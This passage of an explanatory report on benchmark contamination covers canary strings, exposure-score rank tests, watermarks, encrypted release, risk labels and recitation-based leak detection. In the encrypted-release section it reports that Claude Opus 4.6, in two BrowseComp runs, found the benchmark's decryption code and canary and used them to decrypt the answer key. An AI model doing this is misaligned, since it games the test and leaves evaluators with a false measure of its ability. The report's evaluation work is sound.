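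Much of the difference probably comes from code repositories, which developers collect separately from ordinary web pages. Exact search may also have missed copies whose indentation or line breaks had changed. In the June 2025 crawl, 77 of the HumanEval problems were suspicious, but none were dirty. Models can also train on licensed datasets, users' conversations and text generated by other models, which a web search may miss.

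The web-exposure entry in the invented Ostrey lighthouse record reads, "No copy of the question; two pages with the answer; searched 2 June 2026". It has a date but doesn't name the search engine, so another evaluator couldn't repeat the search or judge how much it might have missed. A more useful entry would be "Google's search service for programs, 2 June 2026: question not found, answer found on two pages. Infini-gram mini, Common Crawl of June 2025: question not found, η = 0%". Because this entry names the crawl, a reader can see that the crawl ended 11 months before the question was written, so the crawl result is no evidence that the question has stayed offline.

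## Canary strings

If benchmark files carry a canary string, a developer can keep them out of a training corpus by searching for the string and discarding every document that contains it. Benchmark makers usually add a request not to train on the contents.

Outsiders can also use the same string to test whether a model was trained on text that contained it. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) has more than 10³⁶ possible values, so a model cannot produce it by luck or by reasoning. If a model outputs the string and could not have copied it from the prompt or looked it up on the web, some of its training text almost certainly contained it.

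### From privacy tests to BIG-bench

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used canaries to study privacy, specifically whether a model trained on people's messages might reveal a secret, such as a credit card number, that appeared there only once or twice. The researchers inserted random sequences into the training data and tested the finished model for traces of them. These sequences are named after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a small collection of financial news. Given the sentence up to "078-", the model supplied the remaining digits.

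In 2022, the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, put the same canary string in all of their files. Other benchmark makers followed. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many used a longer string that contains the BIG-bench one, so a developer who filters only for the original also removes their files. Some bloggers add the string to posts about AI evaluation for the same reason.

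Carlini and colleagues knew which strings were in the training data and how many times each appeared, but a benchmark's maker has to infer both from the model.

### The exposure score and the rank test

A language model assigns a probability to any string. Carlini and colleagues work with its log-perplexity, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability:

Px(x) = −log₂ Pr(x)

A lower value means a more probable string. They list all the strings that the random generator could have produced, from most to least probable according to the model, and find the canary's position in the list, which they call its rank. If R is the number of possible strings, then

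exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank

This number measures how strong a trace the canary left in the model. "Exposure score" is a clearer name for it, because a model can train on a string that leaves no trace.

One of their canaries was "The random number is 281265017", chosen from a billion possible nine-digit endings. The trained model ranked it first, which gives the maximum exposure score of log₂ 10⁹, or about 29.9. The second-ranked ending, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. A tester who typed "The random number is" and always took the most probable next digit would not have recovered the canary, because the most probable first digit was 0, not 2. A string's rank can show that a model trained on it even when the model doesn't output it.

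Nobody can rank all the possible values of a 32-digit string, but a random sample is enough for a test. The evaluator generates m alternatives in the same way as the canary and counts how many have a log probability at least as high. If that number is b, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model never trained on the canary, the canary is like any other random string and is equally likely to rank in any of the m + 1 positions. The p-value is the probability that it would rank at least this high by chance.

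Suppose the maker of the invented Ostrey lighthouse benchmark wants to test a model whose weights are public. The maker generates 999 alternatives to the benchmark's 32-digit canary, puts the canary and each alternative after the words "Ostrey benchmark canary", and adds up the base-2 log probabilities of each string's tokens. The canary's total is −96, and the highest total among the alternatives is −120. No alternative scores as high as the canary, so b is 0 and p is 1/1,000. The model would still produce the whole canary only about once in 2⁹⁶ attempts, so asking for it would have found nothing.

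Other results would have been less clear:

| Alternatives that match or beat the canary | Canary's rank | p-value | Estimated exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.005 | 7.6 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| 499 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With 999 alternatives, the estimate cannot go above 10, although the true score may be much higher. A larger sample raises the limit. Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the log-perplexities of the alternatives and used it to estimate how far the canary lay beyond them.

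The alternative strings must have the same format as the canary, including any hyphens or fixed digits. Otherwise, the canary may score higher because of its format. Repeated testing also produces false positives. An evaluator who tests the canaries of 50 benchmarks and counts any p-value up to 0.05 as positive should expect two or three positive results from a model that trained on none of them. The test also needs the model's log probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model but which many commercial services don't provide.

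A high p-value doesn't show that the canary was absent from the training data, because a rare string may have no measurable effect on the model. Carlini and colleagues trained Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, on more than a billion word sequences, with canaries inserted between 1 and 10,000 times. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure scores. Even 10,000 copies produced a score of only 10, which puts the canary in about the top thousandth of the alternatives. Current models are much larger than Smart Compose, and larger models memorize more, but they also train on far more data.

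### Models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string

OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. A 2024 report, summarized in jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), found that GPT-4-base (the model before post-training) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Claude 3 Opus and two models released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, could reproduce it too.

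These reports don't cover any model released in 2026. Newer models are also harder to test informally because many can search the web, where the string is easy to find. A tester has to turn search off or use a version of the model without it.

The 2024 report also tested GPT-4-base on the contents of 19 BIG-bench tasks. The model recalled large portions of the code for four of them: the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, simple arithmetic, a set of social-bias metrics, and the persuasion task "Convince Me". jmason.ie concludes that developers were training on the test data. That is a reasonable reading for those four tasks, though the model may have learned some of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus from GitHub, where it was available before BIG-bench existed. The report found no comparable recall for the other 15 tasks, even though their files carried the same canary string.

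### Developers' filtering policies

Google filters its training data by searching for the text of benchmark questions, not for canary strings. Dave Orr, who works at Google, confirmed this in an online discussion after the Gemini 3 release. Matching the question text removes a copied item even if the canary string wasn't copied with it.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's search for benchmark data misses material that a string filter would easily catch. Its examples are benchmarks that Google didn't think to search for, and blog posts that show a model's work on benchmark problems and include the string as a warning. It also gives the hypothetical case of ornithologists discussing the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds.

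A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, apparently Orr, replied that Google's method is the stronger of the two and should catch both the blog posts and the hummingbird discussion, but that they would prefer to use both methods. The hummingbird example is weak support for canaries, because ornithologists are unlikely to put a canary string in their discussion. The point about unlisted benchmarks is much stronger, because a developer can search only for questions it has collected.

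The two filters miss different documents:

| Document | Filter on the string | Search for question text |
|---|---|---|
| Original file from a benchmark on the developer's list | Removed | Removed |
| File from an unlisted benchmark that includes the BIG-bench string | Removed | Kept |
| Forum post that quotes a listed question without the string | Kept | Removed |
| Blog post with the string and reworded questions | Removed | Probably kept |
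| Reworded question without the string | Kept | Probably kept |

The main drawback of a string filter is that it also deletes pages that mention the string but contain no test items. For most developers, this would be a trivial loss of data.

According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the developer's report on the model's training and testing), Anthropic matched benchmark text and also dropped documents containing the BIG-bench canary or one from the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organization. It sometimes dropped the whole collection a document belonged to. That matters for code repositories, where the string may be in one file and the questions in another.

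Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string anyway. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* calls this case more mysterious than Google's and says that Anthropic's public statements aren't detailed enough to explain it. The filter may have missed copies with unusual formatting, or pages that gave the identifier without the surrounding sentence. The string may also have come from a training stage the filter didn't cover. This shows that at least one copy got through, but the filter may still have removed thousands of others.

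Anthropic acknowledges that its methods let some benchmark material through. Reworded questions from the AIME mathematics competition stayed in the corpus, along with official solutions and model-written answers. The company therefore asks benchmark makers to attach canaries to their items, and people who publish model responses to do the same. Canaries would help identify the answers in OpenEval's records, for example, which a search for the original questions could miss.

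The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 refers readers back to the Opus 4.5 description. The account of training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions deduplication and classification but not canaries, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the filter was still in use.

A canary is a request to keep a test out of training data, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) lists canaries among the existing responses to leakage, along with private tests, new tests and attempts to detect overlap from a model's answers. It argues that developers who publish results on public tests should also release their training data or statistics on how much of each test that data contains, which a canary alone cannot show.

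### What reproduction proves

If a model reproduces a canary string, that is very strong evidence that the string was in its training data. Liu and colleagues found that models can complete some text they never trained on, but this hardly applies to a canary, because a random string has no pattern to continue.

A model's ability to reproduce a canary string is much weaker evidence that its training data contained the test items than that it contained the string. The model may have learned the string from a page about canaries, a blog post whose author added it as a precaution, or another benchmark whose own canary string includes it. For BIG-bench, all three are plausible. Google doesn't filter on the string, so Gemini 3 Pro would probably have trained on many such pages even if Google had removed every BIG-bench question.

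A benchmark with its own string avoids some of this ambiguity. Suppose the Ostrey benchmark's canary is the BIG-bench string followed by 32 new digits. A model that reproduces only the BIG-bench part may never have trained on an Ostrey file. If it also reproduces the new digits, it trained on an Ostrey file or on a page that quotes the full string. Developers who know only the BIG-bench string can still use it to filter out Ostrey files.

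Failure to reproduce the string proves even less, because a model can train on the items without seeing the string. People who copy a question into a forum post usually leave the string behind, and a language model that rewrites the file for use as training data may drop it. A developer could also delete the string but keep the questions, either accidentally during cleaning or on purpose.

Even when the files were in the corpus, a shared string cannot show which items affected a model's score. If a benchmark has 500 items in 10 files, all with the same canary, a model that reproduces the canary may have been trained on one file or all ten. The string is also more likely to be memorized than any single question, because it occurs in every file. GPT-4-base could reproduce the string but recalled large parts of only four of the 19 tasks.

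The canary field in an item record should give the exact string, or a hash of it if the string is secret, and state whether it belongs to the item, the file or the whole benchmark. The entry in the Ostrey record, "Present in every benchmark file", shows a developer what to filter but gives an evaluator no evidence about question 147. The record should include a positive test result only with the model's name and the date.

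### A separate string for each item

Giving each item its own canary string would make the label more specific. But each string would then appear only as often as people copy that item, so a model would memorize it less strongly.

Privacy research gives some idea of how faint the signal is. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) added canaries to single texts, usually one token at the end of an ordinary passage, before fine-tuning several language models on them. They then flagged a canary as part of the training data if the model's loss on it was below a threshold, meaning that the model assigned it an unusually high probability.

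Earlier researchers had chosen such tokens at random. Panda and colleagues chose tokens that rarely occur in the training data, or that had a low probability in that position under the model before fine-tuning. Training can raise the probability of an unlikely token more, which makes the training easier to detect. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, their canaries raised the detection rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

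For a benchmark of 1,000 items of which 100 had leaked, those rates would give the following results.

| Canary design | Leaked items flagged | Clean items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | About 4 | 9 | About 32% |
| Panda and colleagues' design | About 50 | 9 | About 85% |

The better design would make a flag on a single item fairly trustworthy, but it would still miss half of the leaked items. If only 10 items had leaked, it would produce about 5 correct flags and 10 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

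These rates probably don't carry over to pre-training. The fine-tuning set had 36 million tokens, whereas the K2 Team trained its models on about 22 trillion, so one copy of a string would be roughly 600,000 times rarer there. The Smart Compose results also suggest that a string with so few copies may leave no detectable trace.

Weak traces can still be useful when combined. If a model trained on none of the items, each string's rank among its alternatives is equally likely to fall anywhere between the top (0) and the bottom (1). The average over 500 independent strings should then be close to 0.5, with a standard error of 1/√(12 × 500), or about 0.013. An average of 0.45 would be almost four standard errors better than chance, even if no single string had a convincing rank. That would be good evidence that some of the items or their strings had leaked, but it wouldn't identify which.

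A canary string stored in a separate field of the file is easy for a developer to find, but people lose it when they copy only the question. Putting the string inside the question keeps it in those copies, but it may interfere with the model's answer unless the evaluator removes it before testing.

### Statistical watermarks

A statistical watermark replaces the visible string with a slight bias in the wording of the questions that readers don't notice. Before releasing the benchmark, its maker has a language model reword each question. As the model picks each word, the software running it uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two halves, often called green and red, and makes the green words somewhat more likely.

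A model trained on those questions may pick up the bias. To test for it, the maker runs the model on text from the benchmark and counts how often its predicted next word is green. If n is the number of predictions and g the number of green ones, a model that never trained on the questions should give a g close to n/2. The standard score is

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If 5,150 of 10,000 predictions are green, z is 150/50, or 3, which would happen by chance about once in 740 tests. This calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, so the tester should count each repeated context only once. The preceding text also must not reveal the answer, because a model could imitate the watermarked wording in the prompt without having trained on it.

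The watermark survives copying better than a canary string does, since anyone who quotes a question exactly also copies its wording. Like a canary string, it can help detect whether a model was trained on the benchmark, but it is less useful for keeping the benchmark out of training data. Developers would need the secret key to filter on the watermark, and with the key they could also remove it.

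It also cannot label single items. The invented ferry problem has 23 words, so the 51.5% rate in the example would mean an average of 11.8 green predictions, compared with 11.5 by chance. An evaluator would need thousands of predictions to detect a bias that small, and could get them only by combining many questions. The rewording can change a question's difficulty or introduce an error, so people have to check it. The method comes too late for a benchmark that is already public, because unmarked copies remain online.

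### Encrypted release

Canaries and watermarks detect copies after release, while encryption makes the released file useless as training text. Jacovi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that benchmark makers encrypt their test data before putting it online and use a licence that forbids republishing the decrypted version. A web crawler then collects only meaningless characters, but a researcher can follow the instructions to decrypt the file. The password can be public because the purpose is to prevent accidental training, not to keep the questions secret.

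Encryption protects an answer key only until somebody posts the decrypted text. BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, has an encrypted answer key. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of an Anthropic report, attributes most of the contamination to papers and blog posts, though in two runs the model itself found the code and the canary string and used them to decrypt the answers.

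Such leaks can also reach the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that some BrowseComp answers probably entered pre-training because the company had no easy way to identify the pages containing them. To estimate the effect, Anthropic tested the model without web search or other tools and with its separate reasoning step turned off. The model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.9% under normal conditions. In some longer responses, it worked out the answer from what it knew. Among responses of 5,000 tokens or fewer, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization. That figure may still include answers based on facts the model learned from ordinary web pages.

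A benchmark's maker can keep the questions private, but sending them to a commercial model normally gives the model's developer access to them. In August 2026, Google tested a way around this with several partners, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that a Gemini Flash Lite model and the confidential questions ran together in a protected computing environment. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. This setup protects the questions better than encrypting a public file, but other researchers cannot inspect them for errors or check where they came from.

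## Whether risk labels identify inflated scores

An evaluator can combine an item's source, age and web exposure into one label that rates the risk that the item has leaked as low, medium or high. If a model does much better on high-risk items than on low-risk ones, it may have memorized some of the high-risk items, or those items may be easier. People copy questions about famous subjects more often than questions about obscure ones, and a model is more likely to know about a famous subject even if it never trained on the question.

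### What the gap between the groups contains

The gap between the two groups has three parts:

A_high − A_low = E + D + T

A_high and A_low are the model's accuracy on high-risk and low-risk items, and E is the part of the gap that exposure causes. D is how much easier the high-risk items are than low-risk items on the same topic, for a model that has trained on neither. T is the part that comes from differences in topic. For example, T is positive if the high-risk group contains more trivia and the model is good at trivia. LeakScale could measure the effect of exposure directly because every answer had one adapter that learned it and one that did not, but with an ordinary benchmark, an evaluator sees only the sum of E, D and T.

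E also understates the inflation if some low-risk items leaked. Suppose a model trained on 60% of the high-risk items and 20% of the low-risk ones, and exposure raised its accuracy on those items by 10 points. The high-risk score is then 6 points too high and the low-risk score 2 points too high, so E, the difference, is 4 points. If the high-risk items are also 5 points easier than the low-risk ones, the evaluator sees a gap of 9 points. If they are 5 points harder, the gap is −1 point, and the evaluator can't detect the leak from it.

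### Risk labels in Know2Guess

*Know2Guess* tests whether models answer the questions they can and admit when they don't know. It takes 960 answerable questions from five public datasets on commonsense, trivia, medicine, science and problems that combine several facts, and sorts them into three zones. Zone A has better-known subjects, zone B has less well-known ones, and zone C has public questions rewritten to be trickier, for instance by mentioning a plausible wrong answer first. The risk comparison excludes a fourth zone of 240 questions with no supported answer.

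Each risk label is based on the phrasing of the source, how well known the subject is, and how stereotyped the answer is. Of the 867 answerable questions in the test set, 194 are low risk, 142 medium and 531 high. Since all five datasets are public, a model may well have trained on many of the low-risk questions too, which would make E smaller.

The makers tested nine open-weight models. The table shows the gap in percentage points for five of them, first for all low- and high-risk items and then for items matched in three ways. A positive gap means the model did better on high-risk items.

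| Model | All items | Same domain (105 per group) | Same zone (59 per group) | Same zone, domain and question type (10 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.34 | +8.57 | −10.17 | +10 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | +19.87 | +8.57 | +42.37 | −10 |
| Llama-3-8B | +11.31 | +11.43 | +18.64 | +10 |
| Qwen3-8B | +15.78 | +23.81 | +6.78 | 0 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | −43.48 | −2.86 | −79.66 | 0 |

FLAN-T5-XL, an older model with 3 billion parameters, got 45% of the low-risk questions right but only 2% of the high-risk ones. Subject explains most of this gap, which shrank to less than 3 points among questions on the same subject. The paper's results by subject imply that 156 of the model's 174 correct answers were to commonsense questions, and few of those can be in the high-risk group. Commonsense questions may be easier to guess, since the paper's example lists five options, while its examples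 from other subjects require a written answer.

### Why matching did not solve the problem

The strictest comparison in *Know2Guess* matched high- and low-risk items by zone, domain and question type, which left ten items in each group. The gap between the groups was −10, 0 or +10 points for each of the nine models, a difference of at most one correct answer.

So few items matched because the risk labels almost duplicate the other groupings. Even without the requirement for the same question type, only ten low-risk items had a high-risk counterpart in the same zone and domain. Removing those ten from the 725 low- and high-risk items would leave every combination of zone and domain with only one of the two labels. This overlap is partly by design, since the makers used how well known a subject is both to separate zone A from zone B and to assign the risk labels.

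Looser matching keeps more items but brings back other differences between the groups. Qwen3.5-9B did 8.57 points better on high-risk items when *Know2Guess* matched items by domain, but 10.17 points worse when it matched them by zone. Mistral did better on high-risk items under both methods, but the gap varied from 8.57 to 42.37 points. *Know2Guess* attributes the changing results to differences in the makeup of the groups and makes no claim about memorization. An evaluator who ran only the domain comparison might conclude that exposure had helped Qwen3.5-9B, because the 95% confidence interval, from 1.90 to 24.76, excludes zero.

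More items would help only if the labels varied within each kind of question. When accuracy is near 50%, the difference in accuracy between two groups of ten items has a standard error of about 22 points. For the 4-point effect in the earlier example to equal two standard errors, each group would need about 1,250 items, which is more than the whole benchmark contains.

### Scoring the items that remain

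Evaluators can also remove the suspicious items and score the rest. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that leaderboards publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would show readers how much a ranking depends on suspicious items, but the second score is only as reliable as the method for choosing the subset.

In *Know2Guess*, 336 answerable questions remain after removing the high-risk ones. On these, FLAN-T5-Base, which at 0.25 billion parameters is the smallest of the nine models, rises from fifth place to first, with 52.7% correct. Mistral, which is almost a hundred times larger, drops from second to fifth, with 34.5%. The subset contains a much larger share of the commonsense questions that FLAN-T5-Base is good at, so its rise doesn't show that it is the best model once contamination is gone.

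Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the full score minus the clean-subset score the estimated performance gain, or EPG. If c is the share of items flagged as contaminated, a is the accuracy on those items and b is the accuracy on the rest, then

EPG = c·a + (1 − c)·b − b = c·(a − b)

The EPG is therefore the score gap between flagged and unflagged items multiplied by the share of items that are flagged. Even a large gap produces a small EPG if only two items in a thousand are flagged.

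### Using score gains to choose a label

Singh and colleagues use the EPG to judge the labels. In their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), they assume that a good measure of contamination flags items on which the model has an advantage. They applied the method to four measures of text overlap, using 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families, whose training text they could search.

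Each measure gives an item a score from 0 to 1. The one that worked most consistently divides the length of the longest run of tokens the item shares with the corpus by the length of the item. For example, the homework post about the invented ferry problem shares a run of 15 words with the 23-word item. If each word counts as a token and capitals are ignored, the score is 15/23, or about 0.65.

The evaluator then has to choose a threshold above which an item counts as contaminated. If it is too low, the measure flags items for stock phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of". If it is too high, the measure misses items that helped the model. Singh and colleagues tried many thresholds for each model and benchmark and chose the one with the highest value of

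z = EPG / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of items left in the clean subset. A high z means that the gain is large compared with the random variation expected in a subset of that size.

On 10 of the 13 benchmarks, at least some models had a statistically significant gain under the longest-run measure. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. On COPA and Social IQa, two tests of commonsense reasoning, some measures flagged up to about half of the items, but removing them did not meaningfully change the score. Measures that required runs longer than 8 tokens missed many items on which models did unusually well. The researchers conclude that developers had often underestimated contamination because they used measures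 that flagged the wrong items.

A measure that tends to flag easy items also produces a large EPG. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the method and recommend comparing only measures that are likely to capture contamination. They also describe their results as correlational, because they did not retrain a model without the flagged items. Choosing the threshold with the highest z also tends to exaggerate the gain, because it takes advantage of chance differences between the groups.

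One of their examples shows how hard a match can be to interpret. A GSM8K problem asks how many wheels are left after someone assembles "57 cars and 73 motorcycles". The longest match in the training text includes "cars and 73 motorcycles" but has 84 cars instead of 57. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. The researchers think the match probably helped, but larger models are also better at arithmetic.

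ConTAM was not designed for the *Know2Guess* labels, which are not text matches, but they illustrate the danger because the EPGs they produce are weak evidence about leakage. With "high risk" as the flag, Mistral's EPG is 9.7 points and its z is about 3.6, which appears to support the labels strongly, but FLAN-T5-Base's EPG is −23 points.

### Labels based on what a model recites

A label can instead come from the model's own output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers the items that MiMo, Hy3 and two other base models recited from 20 benchmarks after answering a test question. It excludes items that were already in the prompt.

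An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the options or other context, and the reference answer together. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases and equivalent answers did not count. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the whole reference solution. For GSM8K, it had to reproduce the full question and the final number, but not the worked solution.

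ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, met this test most often. After solving one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble" in the first. In one continuation on OpenBookQA, an elementary science benchmark, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches.

The table shows the percentage of items each model reproduced on five of the benchmarks. GPQA-Main consists of graduate-level science questions. The last two rows give the average score on all 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong. They call the second figure the Anti-Hack score.

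| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

These labels are much better evidence of exposure than those in *Know2Guess* because a model is very unlikely to produce a long question, its options and its answer by chance, let alone several in the right order. The labels are also specific to each model, so the same GPQA question can be labelled as leaked for ERNIE but not for DeepSeek.

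WinoGrande is an exception. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model has to work out which of them gets the easier cases in one sentence and the harder cases in the other. A model given one sentence in the prompt can easily write the other without having trained on it. All four models reproduced similar shares of WinoGrande, and the paper warns readers not to treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

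However, the Anti-Hack averages still subtract these matches. WinoGrande accounts for about 0.5 points of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss and a similar share of Hy3's 1.3-point loss. Leaving those matches out would not change the ranking, because MiMo would still lose 4.4 points and ERNIE 16.0.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

In the notation used for the EPG, the ordinary score is c·a + (1 − c)·b. The Anti-Hack score is (1 − c)·b, which removes all credit for leaked items. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on HumanEval is 3.66%, the highest possible for any model that had recited the same 158 of the 164 items, because only the other six still counted.

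The next table shows how ERNIE did on the items it recited and on the others. The paper does not give these counts, so they are calculated from its percentages and the number of items in each benchmark. For GSM8K, the number of recited items could be off by one because of rounding.

| Benchmark | Recited items solved | Other items solved | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 158 of 158 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 100.00 | 3.66 |
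| OpenBookQA | 422 of 427 (99%) | 71 of 73 (97%) | 98.60 | 14.20 |
| GSM8K | 976 of 1,056 or 1,057 (92%) | 227 of 262 or 263 (86–87%) | 91.21 | 17.21 |
| GPQA-Main | 118 of 155 (76%) | 147 of 293 (50%) | 59.15 | 32.81 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 74 points below its ordinary score, while its EPG is about 5 points. If the problems ERNIE recited were as hard as the others, and it had trained on none of the others, 5 points would be the better estimate of the inflation. ERNIE's accuracy on the problems it did not recite is close to the full GSM8K scores of DeepSeek (84%) and Hy3 (85%), which recited few problems. ERNIE's fall from first place to last therefore depends heavily on giving no credit for recited problems.

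The GPQA results give more reason to doubt ERNIE's ordinary score. ERNIE scored 26 points higher on the questions it recited than on the rest, which makes the EPG about 9 points. The other three models recited no complete GPQA item and scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, about the same as ERNIE on the questions it did not recite. This pattern is consistent with a real gain from exposure, but the recited questions could still be easier than the rest.

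An evaluator could check this by looking at how the other three models did on the same 155 questions. If they also did 26 points better on them, difficulty could explain ERNIE's gap. If they did no better, exposure would be the more likely cause. This comparison needs results for every item, but the paper reports only totals. The comparison also assumes that the models have similar strengths, since a model unusually good at chemistry would benefit if more of the recited questions were about chemistry.

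The Anti-Hack score is useful as a stress test. DeepSeek and Hy3 kept almost all of their average scores even under this harsh rule, so the items they recited contributed little to them. A low Anti-Hack score is harder to interpret, because a model that had memorized the test would get one even if it could also solve every problem.

### Why an unflagged item may still have leaked

The strict matching rule produces few false alarms but misses many leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval, with more tests and some different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but the researchers counted only 6.1% of the items as leaked because its code rarely matched the HumanEval+ solution word for word. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 78.66% on HumanEval+ and 3.66% on HumanEval. If reproducing the question were enough to count an item as leaked, the HumanEval+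 score would fall to 1.22%.

ERNIE solved all six of the HumanEval items that it did not fully recite, but this is weak evidence that it could solve new problems. The paper's results imply that ERNIE reproduced the questions for three of the six, and six items would be too few even if none had leaked.

Output length also matters, because the models could write up to 4,096 tokens after each GPQA question but only 256 after each MMLU question, which leaves room for far fewer further items. The test could also miss items that a model had learned in a different order or format. A benchmark with a low percentage in the first table may have leaked less, or the test may have been worse at detecting the leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that finding no matches does not show that the training data was clean.

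Missed leaks also distort the comparison between flagged and unflagged items. If ERNIE trained on most of the GSM8K problems it did not recite, its 86–87% score on them is inflated as well, and the 5-point EPG is too low. The Anti-Hack score gives full credit for leaked items that the test missed, so it is not a guaranteed lower limit on the model's ability.

### Recall of hidden test rules

AI agents can also reveal a test's contents by following requirements that nobody gave them. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks in a computer terminal, and hidden tests check the results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model mentioned a rule from the hidden tests as if it were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3,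 never did. When a task file contradicted one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports its own test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt at each task. An AI judge looked for hidden rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor anything the agent had read while working. It found them on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro (14.3%) and on 1 of 63 for Kimi K3 (1.6%). The paper also reports a test in which each model was given the start of its reasoning and asked to list its instructions. The judge then found hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks for the newer model, K3.1 Pro (51.5%), and on 6 of 66 for the older one (9.1%).

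Asking a model to list instructions may encourage it to invent some, and a plausible invention can match a hidden rule by chance. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test uses. This is suspicious, but the model could know the conventional choral ranges from music textbooks. The difference between the two Kimi models is better evidence, although a more capable model might also be better at guessing what a test will check.

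Another case is more informative because the model used the rule while solving a task, which was about measuring beta radiation from food. Kimi K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to the calculation but decided against it, despite doubts about the physics, because its instructions supposedly forbade it. The task contains no such instruction, and the hidden test accepted the answer. Recited text shows only that a model was exposed to an item, whereas here the supposed rule affected the answer, though the model might have reached the same result without it.

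For MaxxBench, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo looked for an effect on scores by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and updating the tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the comparison, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

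Those drops may have causes other than training on DeepSWE items. A developer can train a model on many similar tasks without using the test itself, a practice known as benchmaxxing, and the model may then handle familiar requirements better than new ones. The altered tasks may also be harder. Separating these explanations would require testing a model that had certainly not been trained on DeepSWE or anything made to resemble it.

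## Paraphrased and semantically equivalent copies

A developer can delete all text that matches a benchmark from a training corpus and still train a model on reworded versions of the same problems. Labels based on searches for matching text also miss these versions.

### Four kinds of copy

The invented ferry problem could appear in training data in any of these forms.

| Kind of copy | Example |
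|---|---|
| Exact copy | A ferry carries 36 cars on its first crossing and 9 fewer on its second. How many cars does it carry in all? |
| Close paraphrase | On one trip a ferry takes 36 cars, and on the next it takes 9 fewer. What is the total? |
| Translation | Eine Fähre befördert auf der ersten Fahrt 36 Autos und auf der zweiten 9 weniger. Wie viele sind es insgesamt? |
| Semantic duplicate with a new story | Mia read 36 pages on Monday and 9 fewer on Tuesday. How many pages did she read? |

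A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses or solves the same problem as a benchmark item in different words. Paraphrases and translations count, but the hardest duplicates to find share little with the item except the calculation. A search for 13-word overlaps would find exact copies but can miss semantic duplicates.

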